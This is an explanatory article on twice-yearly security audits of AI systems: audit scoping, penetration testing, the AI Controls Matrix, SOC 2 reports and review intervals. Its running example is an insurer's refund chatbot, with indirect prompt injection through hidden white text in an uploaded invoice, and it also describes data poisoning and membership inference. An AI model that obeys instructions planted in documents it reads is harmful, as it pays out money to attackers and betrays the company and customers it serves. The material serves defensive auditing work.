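# Security audits of AI systems twice a year: what they cover, how flaws are found and fixed, and what users are told

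## What a security audit of an AI system is

A security audit is a planned examination of a system's security against stated criteria, ending in a report. The auditor looks for weaknesses an attacker could use, so that the system's owner can fix them first. Banks and software companies have bought such audits for decades. AI systems need them for the same reasons as other software, and they have some extra weaknesses because they are built around a model that learned its behaviour from data and takes instructions in ordinary language.

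ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), a standard from one of Europe's official standards bodies, names data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart from traditional software. Data poisoning means adding malicious material to the data a model learns from. Indirect prompt injection means planting text in content an AI system reads so that the system follows it as an instruction.

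The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines a *security audit* as an independent review of a system's records and activities. The review checks whether the system's controls are adequate and whether people follow the stated policy, and it recommends changes. A control is any measure that lowers a risk, such as a password rule or a limit on what a program may delete. An independent review can still be internal, as NIST's *audit* entry allows for audits that an organisation conducts itself or hires someone to conduct on its behalf.

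### The layers of a deployed system

An insurance company in New York might put a customer-service chatbot on its website. Customers would use it to ask about their policies, change their address and claim small refunds. The insurer would rent the model from an AI developer and build the rest of the system itself.

The model is the trained program that turns a customer's message into a reply. Its typical weakness is that a cleverly worded request can get past its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from helping with prohibited uses. For example, a customer might talk the chatbot into explaining how to fake a water-damage claim.

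The model's training data includes old customer conversations that the insurer used to tune the replies. Anyone who could write into those conversations could have poisoned them. ETSI warns that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all, so it tells them to record where public training data came from and when they collected it.

The next part is the instructions and retrieved documents. The insurer writes instructions, called the system prompt, that the model receives before every conversation, and the software adds documents that seem relevant to the question. Prompt injection can happen at this point, for example when a customer uploads a repair invoice with a line in white type telling the chatbot to approve the refund. The model can't reliably distinguish text in the invoice from the insurer's instructions.

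How much damage that line can do depends on the chatbot's tools and permissions. A tool is a function the model can call, such as one that looks up an account or makes a payment. The common mistake is to grant too much access, such as letting the look-up tool open every customer's file when the chatbot only needs the file of the person it is talking to. ETSI's rule is that developers and operators should grant an AI system only the permissions it needs to function, and should assess the risk of each.

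The application code connects these parts to the website, and it can have kinds of security flaws that existed long before AI. For example, if the page displays the model's replies without cleaning them, an attacker who gets code into a reply can run it in someone else's browser.

All of this runs on cloud infrastructure (rented servers and storage). A typical weakness on the insurer's side is a storage folder of customer conversations that anyone on the internet can open. Attackers who target the developer mainly want the model itself. Google's *SAIF Risk Map*, part of the company's framework for AI security, covers both the theft of a model from poorly defended storage and tampering with a model already in use.

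Staff access is the easiest layer to forget. The UK government's guidance for its own digital services, *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, gives an example that fits the insurer exactly. An attacker rings the contact centre, persuades an employee to change the email address on an account, then uses the forgotten-password link to take the account over. The attacker could then read the victim's conversations even if the chatbot's code had no flaws.

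Other frameworks divide the layers differently. Google's *SAIF Map* has four areas (data, infrastructure, model and application), and the *AI Testing Guide* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, sorts 32 tests under the same four headings. Neither has a separate heading for staff access. The OWASP list also includes tests for hallucination and content bias alongside tests for prompt injection, so an auditor who promises to "follow OWASP" still has to say which of the 32 tests count as security.

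Covering more layers is not enough to make an audit good, because many failures happen between layers. In the poisoned invoice example, the model misreads a document, the refund tool carries out the model's instruction, and no code checks the payment. A tester who examined only the model would see an odd reply and miss the lost money. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026), in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link*, reviewed the literature on AI audits that look at how components work together. They screened 4,259 documents, including duplicates, and kept 58. Nearly two-thirds of those proposed or theorised about an audit method rather than applying an existing one. The review also cites a count by Rismani and colleagues in which more than 57% of measures for responsible AI targeted the model and 3% targeted the full system. That count covers fairness and other topics as well as security,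 so it is only a rough guide to what security auditors do, but both it and the small number of documents kept suggest that system-level work is uncommon.

### Audits and the checks that resemble them

Companies use several kinds of checks to support claims that a product is secure, and customers easily confuse them. Here is what each kind looks like for the insurer's chatbot.

| Check | What happens to the chatbot | What the insurer receives |
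|---|---|---|
| Security audit | An auditor compares its design, code, settings and records with agreed criteria, and tests some of them | A report listing each weakness, with a recommended fix |
| Penetration test | Authorised testers try to break in, for example to reach another customer's file, within an agreed scope and time | An account of the routes that worked |
| Red teaming | Testers try to make the chatbot misbehave, for example by coaxing it into helping with fraud | Examples of failures in its behaviour and safeguards |
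| Attestation report | An accounting firm examines whether the insurer's stated controls exist and work | A formal opinion, which the insurer normally shows only to business customers |
| Certification | An accredited body checks the insurer's security management against a published standard, such as ISO/IEC 27001 | A certificate for a fixed term |
| Bug bounty | The insurer invites outsiders to report flaws and pays for valid reports | Single reports, at unpredictable times |

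The results can differ. An accounting firm may correctly find that a manager approved every change to the system prompt, as the insurer said would happen, while the invoice trick still works. (AI companies most often mention the SOC 2 Type 2 attestation report, for which accountants test security controls over a period of months.) A bug bounty may turn up the invoice trick in a week but never examine the storage folder, because outsiders choose where to look and nobody has promised to cover the rest.

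An audit is harder to distinguish from a penetration test. *CHECK penetration testing*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), defines the test as an attempt to breach a system's security "using the same tools and techniques as an adversary might". TechTarget's *security audit* entry treats audits, penetration tests and vulnerability assessments as three separate types of diagnosis. A vulnerability assessment looks for potential weaknesses without attacking them. Kemp, in *Security audits on artificial intelligence systems*, instead counts penetration testing as one part of an audit, alongside checks on data privacy and the model's robustness. Kemp's definition seems more useful for AI because the insurer's auditor would have to attack the chatbot to find the invoice trick and read the records to find that eleven former employees can still log in.

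A reader learns more from a report's scope and author than from its title. According to a note in NIST's glossary, "audit" and "assessment" are not interchangeable, but many people use them as if they were. Davis and colleagues observe that work called an AI audit often lacks the independent oversight that auditors in older industries take for granted.

### From scoping to publication

An audit begins by setting its scope, which lists the components, versions, dates and attackers that it does and does not cover. The client and auditor usually agree on this in a call. According to *The Seven Phases of a Penetration Test*, by the security-testing firm NCC Group, they discuss what to include, how large and complex the system is, and whether a separate test copy is available, since testing can break things. Published checklists such as the AI Controls Matrix can help to fill in the list. As is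 common with AI, the insurer does not own the model, and the UK guidance tells public bodies to get a supplier's explicit consent before testing the supplier's software. If the AI developer refuses, the model's servers are left out of scope, and the report should state this.

The auditor then writes a threat model, which describes what needs protecting, from whom, and how an attacker could reach it. The textbook *Practical AI Security* (No Starch Press) starts from a diagram of the components and how they interact with their surroundings, and notes that a small start-up building on a rented model faces different threats from a multinational selling AI to large companies. For the chatbot, the list of attackers might include an anonymous visitor, a customer with an account, a garage that sends in invoices, and a dishonest employee. ETSI would add attacks specific to AI, such as membership inference,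 in which someone works out from a model's replies whether a particular person's record was in the training data.

Audits differ in how much the auditor is told in advance. In a black-box test, the auditor gets only what a stranger would have, which here is the chat window. In a white-box test, the insurer hands over the source code, the system prompt, the tool definitions and the passwords. Grey-box testing is in between, and the auditor might get a customer account and a description of the tools. NCC Group recalls that testers agreed in theory that they should assume a knowledgeable attacker, but ran most tests black-box because that seemed closer to real life.

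A black-box test is only partly realistic, because a real attacker can spend months on the chatbot, while the auditor has a fixed number of paid days and may use half of them to work out what the insurer could have explained in an hour. *Penetration testing*, advice from Jisc, the UK's network provider for universities, says that testers usually charge by the day, that black-box work costs far more, and that most organisations need only white-box testing.

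Testing combines automated tools with human testers. The UK guidance recommends automating the search for basic flaws and leaving testers to look for those a more advanced attacker would find. A language model can reply differently to the same message, so one failed attack proves little. A careful tester repeats the attack and records how often it succeeds.

Each weakness the auditor records is called a finding. The auditor rates its severity by how much harm it allows and how easily someone could exploit it. Many testers use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which runs from 0 to 10. Some flaws are easy to exploit but do little harm, and others are the reverse. For example, suppose anyone can try the invoice trick, which works one time in ten and pays out $40, while a second flaw exposes every customer's file, but only to someone who already has an employee's password. Reasonable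 auditors could disagree about which is more severe, so a good report includes the reasoning along with the score.

The insurer sees a draft first so that it can correct factual mistakes. It may also argue for lower ratings, which is the first real test of the auditor's independence. Under the UK guidance, the final report should include a summary that non-specialists can follow and enough detail for the technical team to decide what to fix first.

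Remediation means removing a weakness or reducing its effect. The insurer can close the storage folder in an afternoon. It probably cannot make the model immune to planted instructions, so it reduces their effect, for example by having an employee approve every refund above $20. When developers cannot resolve a threat, ETSI's standard requires them to tell the company that operates the system, and that company must tell its users.

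The auditor then does a fix review, checking whether the insurer has resolved each finding. RootGuard's *Penetration Testing*, a set of practitioner's notes, describes this simply as follow-up testing after the report, but AI systems need more care. A line added to the system prompt may block only the exact wording the auditor used, so the auditor has to try new variants, which takes more work than repeating the old attack.

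Publishing the results is the last step of an audit, if it happens at all. Under the UK guidance, government teams should mark test reports as sensitive and share them with the technical team, the service's owner and the senior managers who need to understand the risks, but the guidance doesn't list anyone outside government. ETSI's standard gives users somewhat more information because it requires operators to tell them about security-relevant updates and explain these clearly, but users still learn much less than they would from reading the auditor's findings.

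### What "bi-annual" means

People who ask for regular audits often ask for them "bi-annually", which is ambiguous. Merriam-Webster's *What's the difference between 'biannual' and 'semiannual'?* accepts both "twice a year" and "every two years" as possible meanings. Merriam-Webster's dictionary entry *biannual* gives twice a year as the usual sense, with "biennial" for every two years. That convention is sensible, but "every six months" is safer in a contract.

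The ambiguity entered law in New York, where the state's Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) regulates banks and insurers. The first draft of its cybersecurity rule, NYDFS's *Cybersecurity Requirements for Financial Services Companies* (2016), would have required a penetration test at least once a year and a vulnerability assessment at least every quarter. The Department received more than 150 comments, including many requests for more flexibility. It replied in NYDFS's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR* that it had revised the testing section, among others, to follow each firm's own assessment of its risks.

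The final text of 23 NYCRR Part 500 took effect in March 2017. It required firms without effective continuous monitoring to carry out annual penetration testing and "bi-annual vulnerability assessments", according to the section reproduced in Proteus Cyber's *Penetration Testing and Vulnerability Assessments*. The definitions in NYDFS's *Redline Comparison of Revised Proposed 23 NYCRR 500 and Final 23 NYCRR* (2017) do not include "bi-annual", and NYDFS's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding 23 NYCRR Part 500* (2017) uses the word again without explaining it.

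The drafting history still makes "bi-annually" much more likely to mean twice a year, though this is an inference. If it meant every two years, the Department would have cut the assessments from four a year to one every two years, and firms would be doing this cheap check half as often as the expensive one. The 2016 draft also required each firm's head of security to report to the board "at least bi-annually", which the final rule changed to "at least annually". If "bi-annually" meant every two years, that change doubled the required reports in a revision that otherwise eased the burden on firms.

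NYDFS's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023) removed the word "bi-annual" and the exemption for firms with continuous monitoring, and it prints the deleted passages in brackets beside the new ones. Every covered firm must now have a penetration test at least once a year, from both inside and outside its systems. Debevoise's *A Summary of the Final Amendments to the NYDFS Cyber Rules* (2023) dates this requirement from 29 April 2024. Instead of bi-annual assessments, firms must run automated scans, and manually review whatever the scans cannot cover, as often as their risk assessment calls for and promptly after any material change to a system.

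Neither version amounts to a twice-yearly security audit. The 2017 assessments covered "publicly known" vulnerabilities, and a scanner that checks for known software flaws would pass the insurer's chatbot without detecting the invoice trick. A separate clause in the amendment covers audits for the largest firms, broadly those with more than 2,000 employees or over $1 billion in yearly revenue. An earlier draft, NYDFS's *Proposed Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2022), would have made these firms hire external auditors at least once a year. The adopted text lets them use internal auditors who are free of management's influence, and bases the timing on each firm's risk assessment.

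Auditing after changes suits AI systems because they can change often between scheduled audits. ETSI advises developers to treat a major update as a new version of the model and to test its security again. The insurer's developer might release two such updates between the January and July audits, and the insurer might rewrite the system prompt every week. A six-monthly audit would still catch problems that build up slowly, such as forgotten staff accounts, but for much of the time between audits, its findings would describe a version of the chatbot that customers no longer use.

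## A published checklist for scope: the AI Controls Matrix

The insurer and its auditor can start from the AI Controls Matrix when deciding what to audit, because they would probably leave something out if they worked from memory. The matrix is a free spreadsheet from the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security standards for cloud services. The current version came out in June 2026 and has 247 control objectives in 18 domains (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). Each control objective states in a sentence or two what a company should have in place.

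Most of the list covers ordinary security. The Alliance made it by extending its older checklist for cloud services, so it includes backups, encryption keys, data centres and staff devices, even whether laptop screens lock automatically. One domain, Model Security, is entirely new. Its 13 controls cover topics such as poisoned models and the protection of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The older domains also include AI controls. Application security, for example, now has one on limiting what an agent (a model that takes actions through tools) can do.

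The Alliance also checked how many of its 247 controls have a counterpart in other frameworks. It found that 110 have none in NIST's AI risk framework and its companion for generative AI, 85 have none in the EU AI Act, and only 5 have none in ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. These figures measure how closely each document resembles the Alliance's list, so a low match doesn't make a document bad. As Bregkou explains, NIST's framework describes how to manage risk and leaves infrastructure security to other NIST publications. An auditor who used only NIST's framework to set the scope of the chatbot's audit would still have to add the storage folder and the encryption keys.

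### Who answers for which control

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) defines five roles and divides the work among them. A model provider trains the model, and a cloud service provider supplies the computers. An orchestrated service provider runs a platform that connects models to a company's systems. An application provider builds the product that people use, and an AI customer is an organisation that uses AI services or products from others. The insurer is an application provider because it built its own chatbot. If it had bought a finished one, it would be an AI customer. The policyholders who type in questions have no role in the scheme.

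The same control can mean different work for each role. The table compares three roles, using the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026), *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) and *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026).

| Duty | Model provider | Application provider | AI customer |
|---|---|---|---|
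| Independent assessment | Covers training environments, data pipelines and deployment | Covers the user-facing product, the code behind it and its connections to other services | Covers the customer's own settings and use, and does not rely solely on the provider's audits |
| Fixing findings | Retests the repaired model, under attack where that applies | Checks each fix after it goes live | Asks vendors for evidence of their fixes, and records any risk it decides to accept |
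| Responding to change | Reassesses after retraining or a new model design | Reassesses after adding AI features or changing suppliers | Reassesses when a provider updates the model |

An application provider must also go through all 247 controls and mark each one as its own, a supplier's or its customer's, with a reason. The insurer therefore has to mark the controls for the AI developer's servers as the developer's and can't silently leave them out. Under another control, its contracts with suppliers should include a right to audit them or have a third party assess them. A small insurer may struggle to get that clause from a large AI developer, and would then depend on whatever reports the developer chooses to share.

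### Yearly assessments and what triggers more

Six of the controls cover auditing. They require an independent assessment at least once a year. The company must also plan its assessments by risk, so a tool that pays out money should get more attention than one that looks up office hours.

The guidelines call for a further assessment after a significant change or when a new risk emerges. Their examples of significant changes include new AI features and a switch of cloud services, but they set no threshold, so the insurer would have to decide whether rewording the system prompt counts.

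According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an auditor should be able to trace every finding to a plan with dates, a status, a named owner and evidence of completion. The auditor also checks that someone verified the fix after it went live. When audits are repeated, these records let the July auditor start from the January list and ask about anything still open.

Under the matrix, companies must look for vulnerabilities at least monthly and update their detection tools at least weekly. Penetration tests by outsiders need only be "periodic". A twice-yearly audit goes beyond the matrix's yearly minimum, but it can't replace the monthly checks.

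For most controls, the auditor looks for evidence that the company did something, such as a test report or an approval record. The guidelines for the control on keeping instructions separate from data go further and call for the auditor to attack the system directly. For example, the auditor can put text that looks like an instruction into a field meant for data, a test that could catch the invoice trick.

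### Vague wording in governance documents

A rule that requires "periodic" testing lets a company test every five years and still claim to comply. *Quantifying Security Vulnerabilities* (2025) looked for this kind of weakness in three documents that companies sometimes use as security guides: NIST's AI risk framework, a toolkit on AI and data protection from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), and the EU's Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a set of self-assessment questions.

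Five researchers read the documents line by line. They recorded a "security concern" wherever following a recommendation as written could weaken security or expose sensitive data. They rated each concern's likelihood from 1 to 5 and its severity from 1 to 4. Four industry experts reviewed a subset, chosen mainly from the higher-risk concerns, and a concern stayed in only if at least three of them supported it.

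The researchers counted 136 concerns: 78 in the NIST framework, 30 in the ICO toolkit and 28 in ALTAI. The largest group, 60 concerns, involved processes that the documents did not define well enough to carry out. Another 33 involved ambiguous terms, such as NIST's undefined "acceptable limits". The ICO toolkit suggests that organisations map how data flows through a system but doesn't require it.

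The count provides a useful list of things to specify, but it doesn't show how secure any AI system is, because the researchers examined documents and tested no running systems. They assumed that an organisation would follow one document alone, though most would combine it with other rules. They also acknowledge that the ICO toolkit and ALTAI were not written mainly as security standards, that they may have missed some concerns, and that their ratings are subjective. One incident they use as an illustration, a 2017 data leak at the web company Cloudflare, happened six years before NIST published its framework.

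The study's percentages deserve less weight than its examples. Its abstract states that the NIST framework leaves 69% of identified risks "unaddressed", but the formula behind it measures only the share of concerns the researchers rated high-risk. The discussion section gives 56% for the same measure, and the study's breakdown (49 of 78) works out to 63%.

The researchers did not examine the AI Controls Matrix, but its "periodic" penetration test might well have counted as a concern under their definition. An auditor can remove such vagueness when writing the scope by replacing each word like "periodic" with a date or a number.

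### Flaws between components

Precise wording doesn't help if each company checks only its own part. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* advise that an independent assessment focus on the components, processes and data the provider is responsible for. That is a sensible way to divide the work, but the developer's auditor and the insurer's could then both miss the poisoned invoice, because each would see only half of the problem.

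The example shows that separate checks can miss a flaw, but it is harder to establish how often they do. Davis and colleagues argue for system-level audits partly by analogy with aviation, where auditors have examined how parts work together since the 1960s. They attribute the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people, largely to system-level failures. Boeing had updated the flight-control software without adequate review, and pilots were not trained for the errors that followed.

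Their review sorts such failures into three groups by where they can occur: between parts of one AI system, such as the data and the model; between the system and the people or organisation using it; and between two AI systems. The poisoned invoice belongs in the first group. An employee approving every refund without reading it would belong in the second.

The researchers selected audits for the review because they dealt with integration, but even these rarely measured it. About 10% assessed whether the connections between parts were compatible, and only 7% assessed oversight, meaning whether someone had clear authority over decisions. One study of skin-cancer software claimed to audit whole systems but reported only measures of the model's performance. Access was a common obstacle because the parts often belong to different companies. Only about a quarter of the documents discussed involving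 outside vendors.

This evidence supports the claim that integration gets too little attention, but it doesn't show how many flaws component checks miss. Measuring that would require auditing the same systems both by component and as a whole, then comparing the findings, and the review reports no such comparison. Its searches also date from November 2024, so they missed nearly two years of work on AI agents before the review came out, and they favoured academic databases over industry reports.

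Still, an auditor can follow a planted instruction all the way to the payment record without waiting for a measured miss rate, because this extra step adds little work to a test that already covers the model and the refund tool.

### A one-page scope for the refund chatbot

The following scope is for a January audit of the insurer's chatbot, which retrieves company documents and can issue refunds. The tests and numbers are illustrative.

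The audit covers the version of the chatbot running on 11 January. The insurer records the model version, system prompt, tool definitions and document sources on that date. Testing lasts ten working days and uses a separate copy with invented customers and no real money. The auditor has a customer account and can read the code and the system prompt. The audit considers attacks by an anonymous visitor, a customer with an account, a garage that sends in invoices, and an employee who can edit company documents.

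| In scope | Test | When to repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices and retrieved documents | Plant instructions in 30 documents, try each 20 times, and follow every attempt through to the payment record | Every six months, and after a change of model or document source |
| Refund tool | Try to pay the wrong person, claim twice, or get more than $20 without an employee's approval | After a change to the tool, its limits or the approval step |
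| Document search | Ask for another customer's file and for internal documents | Every six months, and after a change to permissions |
| Stored replies | Check whether one customer can receive a reply saved for another | After a change to how the chatbot stores replies |
| Website code | Test for common web flaws, including code hidden in the chatbot's replies | After a major release, with automated scans every month |
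| Staff access | Compare the people who can edit prompts, documents and refund limits with the current staff list | Every six months |
| Earlier findings | Repeat each old attack with new wording | Every six months |

The scope leaves out four things and gives a reason for each:

- The AI developer's training data and servers, because the developer has not consented to testing. The insurer will ask for the developer's latest audit report and note what it covers.
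- The cloud company's buildings and hardware, which the cloud company's own auditors examine.
- Staff laptops and phones, which the insurer's general IT audit covers.
- Wrong or biased answers that give an attacker no advantage. A separate quality review deals with these.

Several of the tests come from controls in the matrix, including those on separating instructions from data (AIS-15), limits on agents (AIS-11), stored replies (AIS-14) and following up on findings (A&A-06). The insurer chose the six-month interval, which suits things that change gradually, such as a document library that grows every week. The refund limit stays the same until someone edits it, so there is less reason to retest it on a fixed date.

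The developer can change the model without the insurer doing anything, so the insurer's contract should require notice of new versions early enough to rerun the invoice test before customers use them.

Few companies could pay an outside auditor to check edits to the system prompt every week. Instead, the insurer's own staff can save the auditor's successful attacks and run them before each edit goes live. Every six months, the auditor checks the test results for a sample of the edits. This follows the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines on releases, under which auditors sample changes, including prompt updates, and confirm that the right people approved them before release.

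### Self-assessment and outside audit in STAR for AI

STAR for AI is the Alliance's scheme for showing customers how a company measures up against the matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes two levels. For Level 1, a company fills in a questionnaire about its own controls, currently 320 questions long, and the Alliance lists the company in a public registry. No outside auditor checks the answers, although a company can have software assess them and earn an extra badge.

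Level 2 requires an outside assessment. It opened on 20 November 2025, and Microsoft and Zendesk were the first companies to reach it, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2025). At first a company needed an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, a completed questionnaire and an automated score, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Understanding STAR for AI Level 2*. Companies can now also qualify by extending an ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report to cover the matrix. On the ISO routes, the auditor must submit the certificate to the registry, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *Submission Guide* (2026).

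A Level 1 listing contains only what a company reports about itself. Level 2 is stronger evidence, but mainly about management, because the Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditors Guidance Document STAR for AI Certification* (2026) has auditors score how effectively a company implements and manages its controls. As with an attestation report, a good result doesn't rule out the invoice trick. Before relying on a Level 2 listing, a buyer should ask which product the auditor examined, whether anyone tested it by attacking it, and when.

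## Recurring audit reports at OpenAI and Amazon, and the gap between reviews

If the insurer rents its model from OpenAI and its servers from Amazon, it probably can't send its own auditor into either company, so it has to rely on reports from the auditors those companies hire. The usual report is a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) Type 2, which accountants prepare under standards set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA).

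### How accountants produce a SOC 2 report

The company's managers first describe the system and its controls and sign a statement, called an assertion, that the description is accurate and the controls are sound. The auditor then examines the evidence and gives an opinion on the same points. According to Journal of Accountancy, every SOC 2 report covers the design of the controls, but only Type 2 reports also cover whether the controls operated effectively.

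Companies normally keep these reports confidential, but anyone can read ContractPod Technologies' *Type 2 SOC 2 2024* (2025) online. ContractPod sells software for managing contracts, with an AI assistant called Leah that uses technology from OpenAI, IBM and others. The report covers the twelve months to 30 September 2024.

ContractPod's auditor, A-LIGN, asked staff how a control worked, watched them apply it, read documents and system settings, and sometimes carried out a procedure itself. When staff repeat a control many times, an auditor usually checks a sample. For example, ContractPod's managers stated that the company scanned for vulnerabilities every month, and A-LIGN read the scan results for some of those months. The "period" in a Type 2 report matters because it is harder for a company to fabricate a year of scan results than to tidy up its settings for one inspection day.

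If a control fails a test, the auditor records an exception. For example, the SOC 2 report of ANS (2024), a British IT services company, covers a rule that staff must acknowledge the employee handbook every year. The auditor picked 25 employees, and none had done so. ANS's managers replied that new recruits sign the handbook when they join, and that the company was looking to add the yearly signature to each employee's annual review. Another control required ANS to tell users if it leaked their personal information. The auditor had no real case to check because no such leak occurred during the period.

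### What the auditor's opinion leaves out

Both ContractPod and ANS have outsiders run a penetration test every year. To check this control, A-LIGN read the results of ContractPod's test and recorded "No exceptions noted." This means only that the yearly test took place, and the entry would be the same however many serious flaws the testers found. ANS's auditor checked that company's test in the same way.

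A SOC 2 report therefore can't show whether a model resists attack unless one of the company's controls requires someone to attack it. Even then, the auditor may only confirm that the attack happened. ContractPod's managers specified the controls, and A-LIGN states that it limited its examination to those controls and the AICPA's criteria. An attacker could plant instructions for Leah in a contract, as with the insurer's poisoned invoice. A-LIGN could give a favourable opinion on the firewalls, backups and passwords even if no one had tried this.

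The opinion also depends on other companies. ContractPod runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which A-LIGN did not examine, assuming instead that Azure's own controls work. Azure is the only supplier the report treats this way, although Leah also uses OpenAI's technology. Customers have duties too, such as checking that the data going into and out of the system is complete and accurate. If Leah misreads a lease's expiry date, ContractPod's controls may still have all worked as described, and the customer's lawyers are responsible for catching the mistake.

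The quality of the auditor also matters. In Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility*, published in February 2026, accountants warned that a push for quick, high-volume reports could reduce quality and objectivity. The next month, an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve, a start-up that automates compliance work, of fabricating SOC 2 evidence and sending customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks, according to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). Delve denies this and says the supposedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates and that independent auditors are responsible for the opinions.

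The accusation is unproven, but the AICPA was already worried about SOC 2 work. Its staff planned to begin identifying upcoming peer reviews of firms that do this work on 1 June and to contact the reviewers early, according to Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks*. In a peer review, one accounting firm checks another's work. The content of SOC 2 reports may change too. The AICPA has announced a proposed update of the SOC 2 criteria and a new AI assurance service with AIUC, a company that insures AI risks, according to headlines on its *Audit & Assurance* page from October 2026. It is too early to know whether either will lead auditors to attack models themselves.

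### Reporting periods and why Amazon's overlap

OpenAI and Amazon have both published the dates of their recent SOC 2 reports.

| Company | Period | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1 January to 30 June 2025 | Six months |
| OpenAI | 1 July 2025 to 30 June 2026 | Twelve months |
| Amazon | 1 October 2024 to 30 September 2025 | Twelve months |
| Amazon | 1 April 2025 to 31 March 2026 | Twelve months |

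OpenAI's dates come from its *Trust Portal*, a website for its security documents. OpenAI's second period begins as soon as the first ends. Amazon's dates are for its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), and come from AWS's *Fall 2025 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* and *Spring 2026 SOC 1, 2, and 3 reports are now available* (Bajwa, Jain and Murphy, 2026). Amazon's periods overlap by six months, from April to September 2025.

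The overlap gives customers recent evidence without shortening the period each report covers. AWS's *SOC* page says a new report usually comes out nine to ten weeks after its period ends. When the report for the year to March appears in late May, its latest evidence is about two months old. By late November, just before the next report, that evidence is almost eight months old. If Amazon reported only once a year, it would be about fourteen months old before the next report came out.

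Amazon could keep its reports just as current by covering six months in each, without overlap, but a control that operates once a year, such as a penetration test in October, would then be missing from the January-to-June report. With twelve-month periods, every report should include an annual test.

OpenAI's customers have waited longer. In early July 2026, the newest SOC 2 report they could have read covered a period that ended on 30 June 2025, more than a year earlier. If OpenAI keeps to consecutive yearly periods, this gap will recur every summer. Two reports are too few to show whether OpenAI has settled on that schedule.

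Amazon also gives customers a bridge letter, which it updates every month to cover the time since the last report. A bridge letter is normally the company's own statement, without a new opinion from an auditor, so it is weaker evidence than the report.

Amazon's auditor, Ernst & Young, could use the same evidence for the months that both reports cover, so two reports a year don't mean twice as much checking. The frequent cycle is more useful for new parts of the system, because Amazon adds new data-centre regions to the scope at the next available cycle. The number of services in scope rose from 185 to 188 between the two reports. Customers can check Amazon's public list to see whether the AI service they use is in scope.

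### Which OpenAI products the reports cover

A table dated 28 July in OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) shows whether eight business products are covered by three audits: SOC 2 Type 2, ISO/IEC 27001 for security management and ISO/IEC 27701 for privacy management. Six products have all three: ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT for Education, ChatGPT for Healthcare, ChatGPT for Teachers, the API Platform and Codex (OpenAI's assistant for coding and other work). ChatGPT Business and OpenAI Presence, a platform for voice and chat agents, have two of the three. OpenAI lists two government products separately, under US government programmes.

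A company such as the insurer would rent a model through the API Platform. The insurer can therefore use OpenAI's SOC 2 report as evidence about OpenAI's side of the chatbot, but not about its own refund tool, because OpenAI does not control that tool.

The table has no consumer version of ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Security & privacy* page also limits the SOC 2 examination to the API and ChatGPT business products. The page also lists OpenAI's AI management system under ISO/IEC 42001, which covers both consumer and business products, and the payment-card standard PCI-DSS, which covers the parts of ChatGPT that help process payments. Neither gives people who use ChatGPT at home an auditor's opinion on whether security controls worked over a stated period, which business customers get from SOC 2.

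The omission of consumer ChatGPT from the scope list doesn't show that it is less secure. The two versions may share servers, staff and many controls, so some of the auditor's work may apply to both, but consumers can't confirm this from the list. Anthropic also lists its SOC 2 reports under commercial products, such as Claude for Work and its API, and has a separate page for consumer plans.

### Who can read each document

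Most users can't read the SOC 2 reports, even for products in scope. OpenAI gives its latest report only to people who log in to its portal with an active account. Salesforce also makes OpenAI's report available, but readers must first accept the legal terms on its *SOC 2 Report* page, for their employer as well as themselves. Under those terms, the documents are OpenAI's confidential information. Amazon requires a non-disclosure agreement.

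Accountants restrict the readership of these reports partly because some readers could misunderstand them. A-LIGN wrote its report on ContractPod for customers, prospective customers, business partners, regulators and others who understand the service, the controls and their limits. A reader who didn't know that A-LIGN left Azure out could easily trust the opinion too much. A detailed list of controls could also help an attacker. However, ContractPod and ANS both put their reports on the open web, despite the "Proprietary and Confidential" label on each page.

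Amazon also publishes a SOC 3 report, a summary of the SOC 2 report that anyone can download. It includes Ernst & Young's favourable opinion but leaves out internal details, such as which tests the firm ran. StackPosture (2026), a site that tracks companies' security documents, lists a SOC 3 for OpenAI too, although OpenAI does not mention one on its *Security & privacy* page. OpenAI's ISO/IEC 27001 certificate is public. A certificate has even less detail than a SOC 3 report, but it shows which services the certifying body assessed and against which standard.

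### How long a flaw stays unfound

A simple calculation shows how much the time between reviews matters for audits in which someone looks for flaws, such as the insurer's twice-yearly audit. A SOC 2 report that only confirms that a penetration test took place would almost certainly not reveal the invoice trick, however often it was issued.

Suppose reviews take place every T months and each one has a chance p of catching a particular flaw. The flaw appears at a random moment between two reviews, so the wait until the next review averages T/2. If every review has the same chance of success, it takes 1/p reviews on average to catch the flaw. One of those comes after the initial wait of T/2, and each of the others adds another T months. The average time before someone finds the flaw is therefore:

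T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

| Time between reviews | Chance of catching the flaw each time | Average time until someone finds it |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 60% | 14 months |
| 6 months | 60% | 7 months |
| 6 months | 30% | 17 months |

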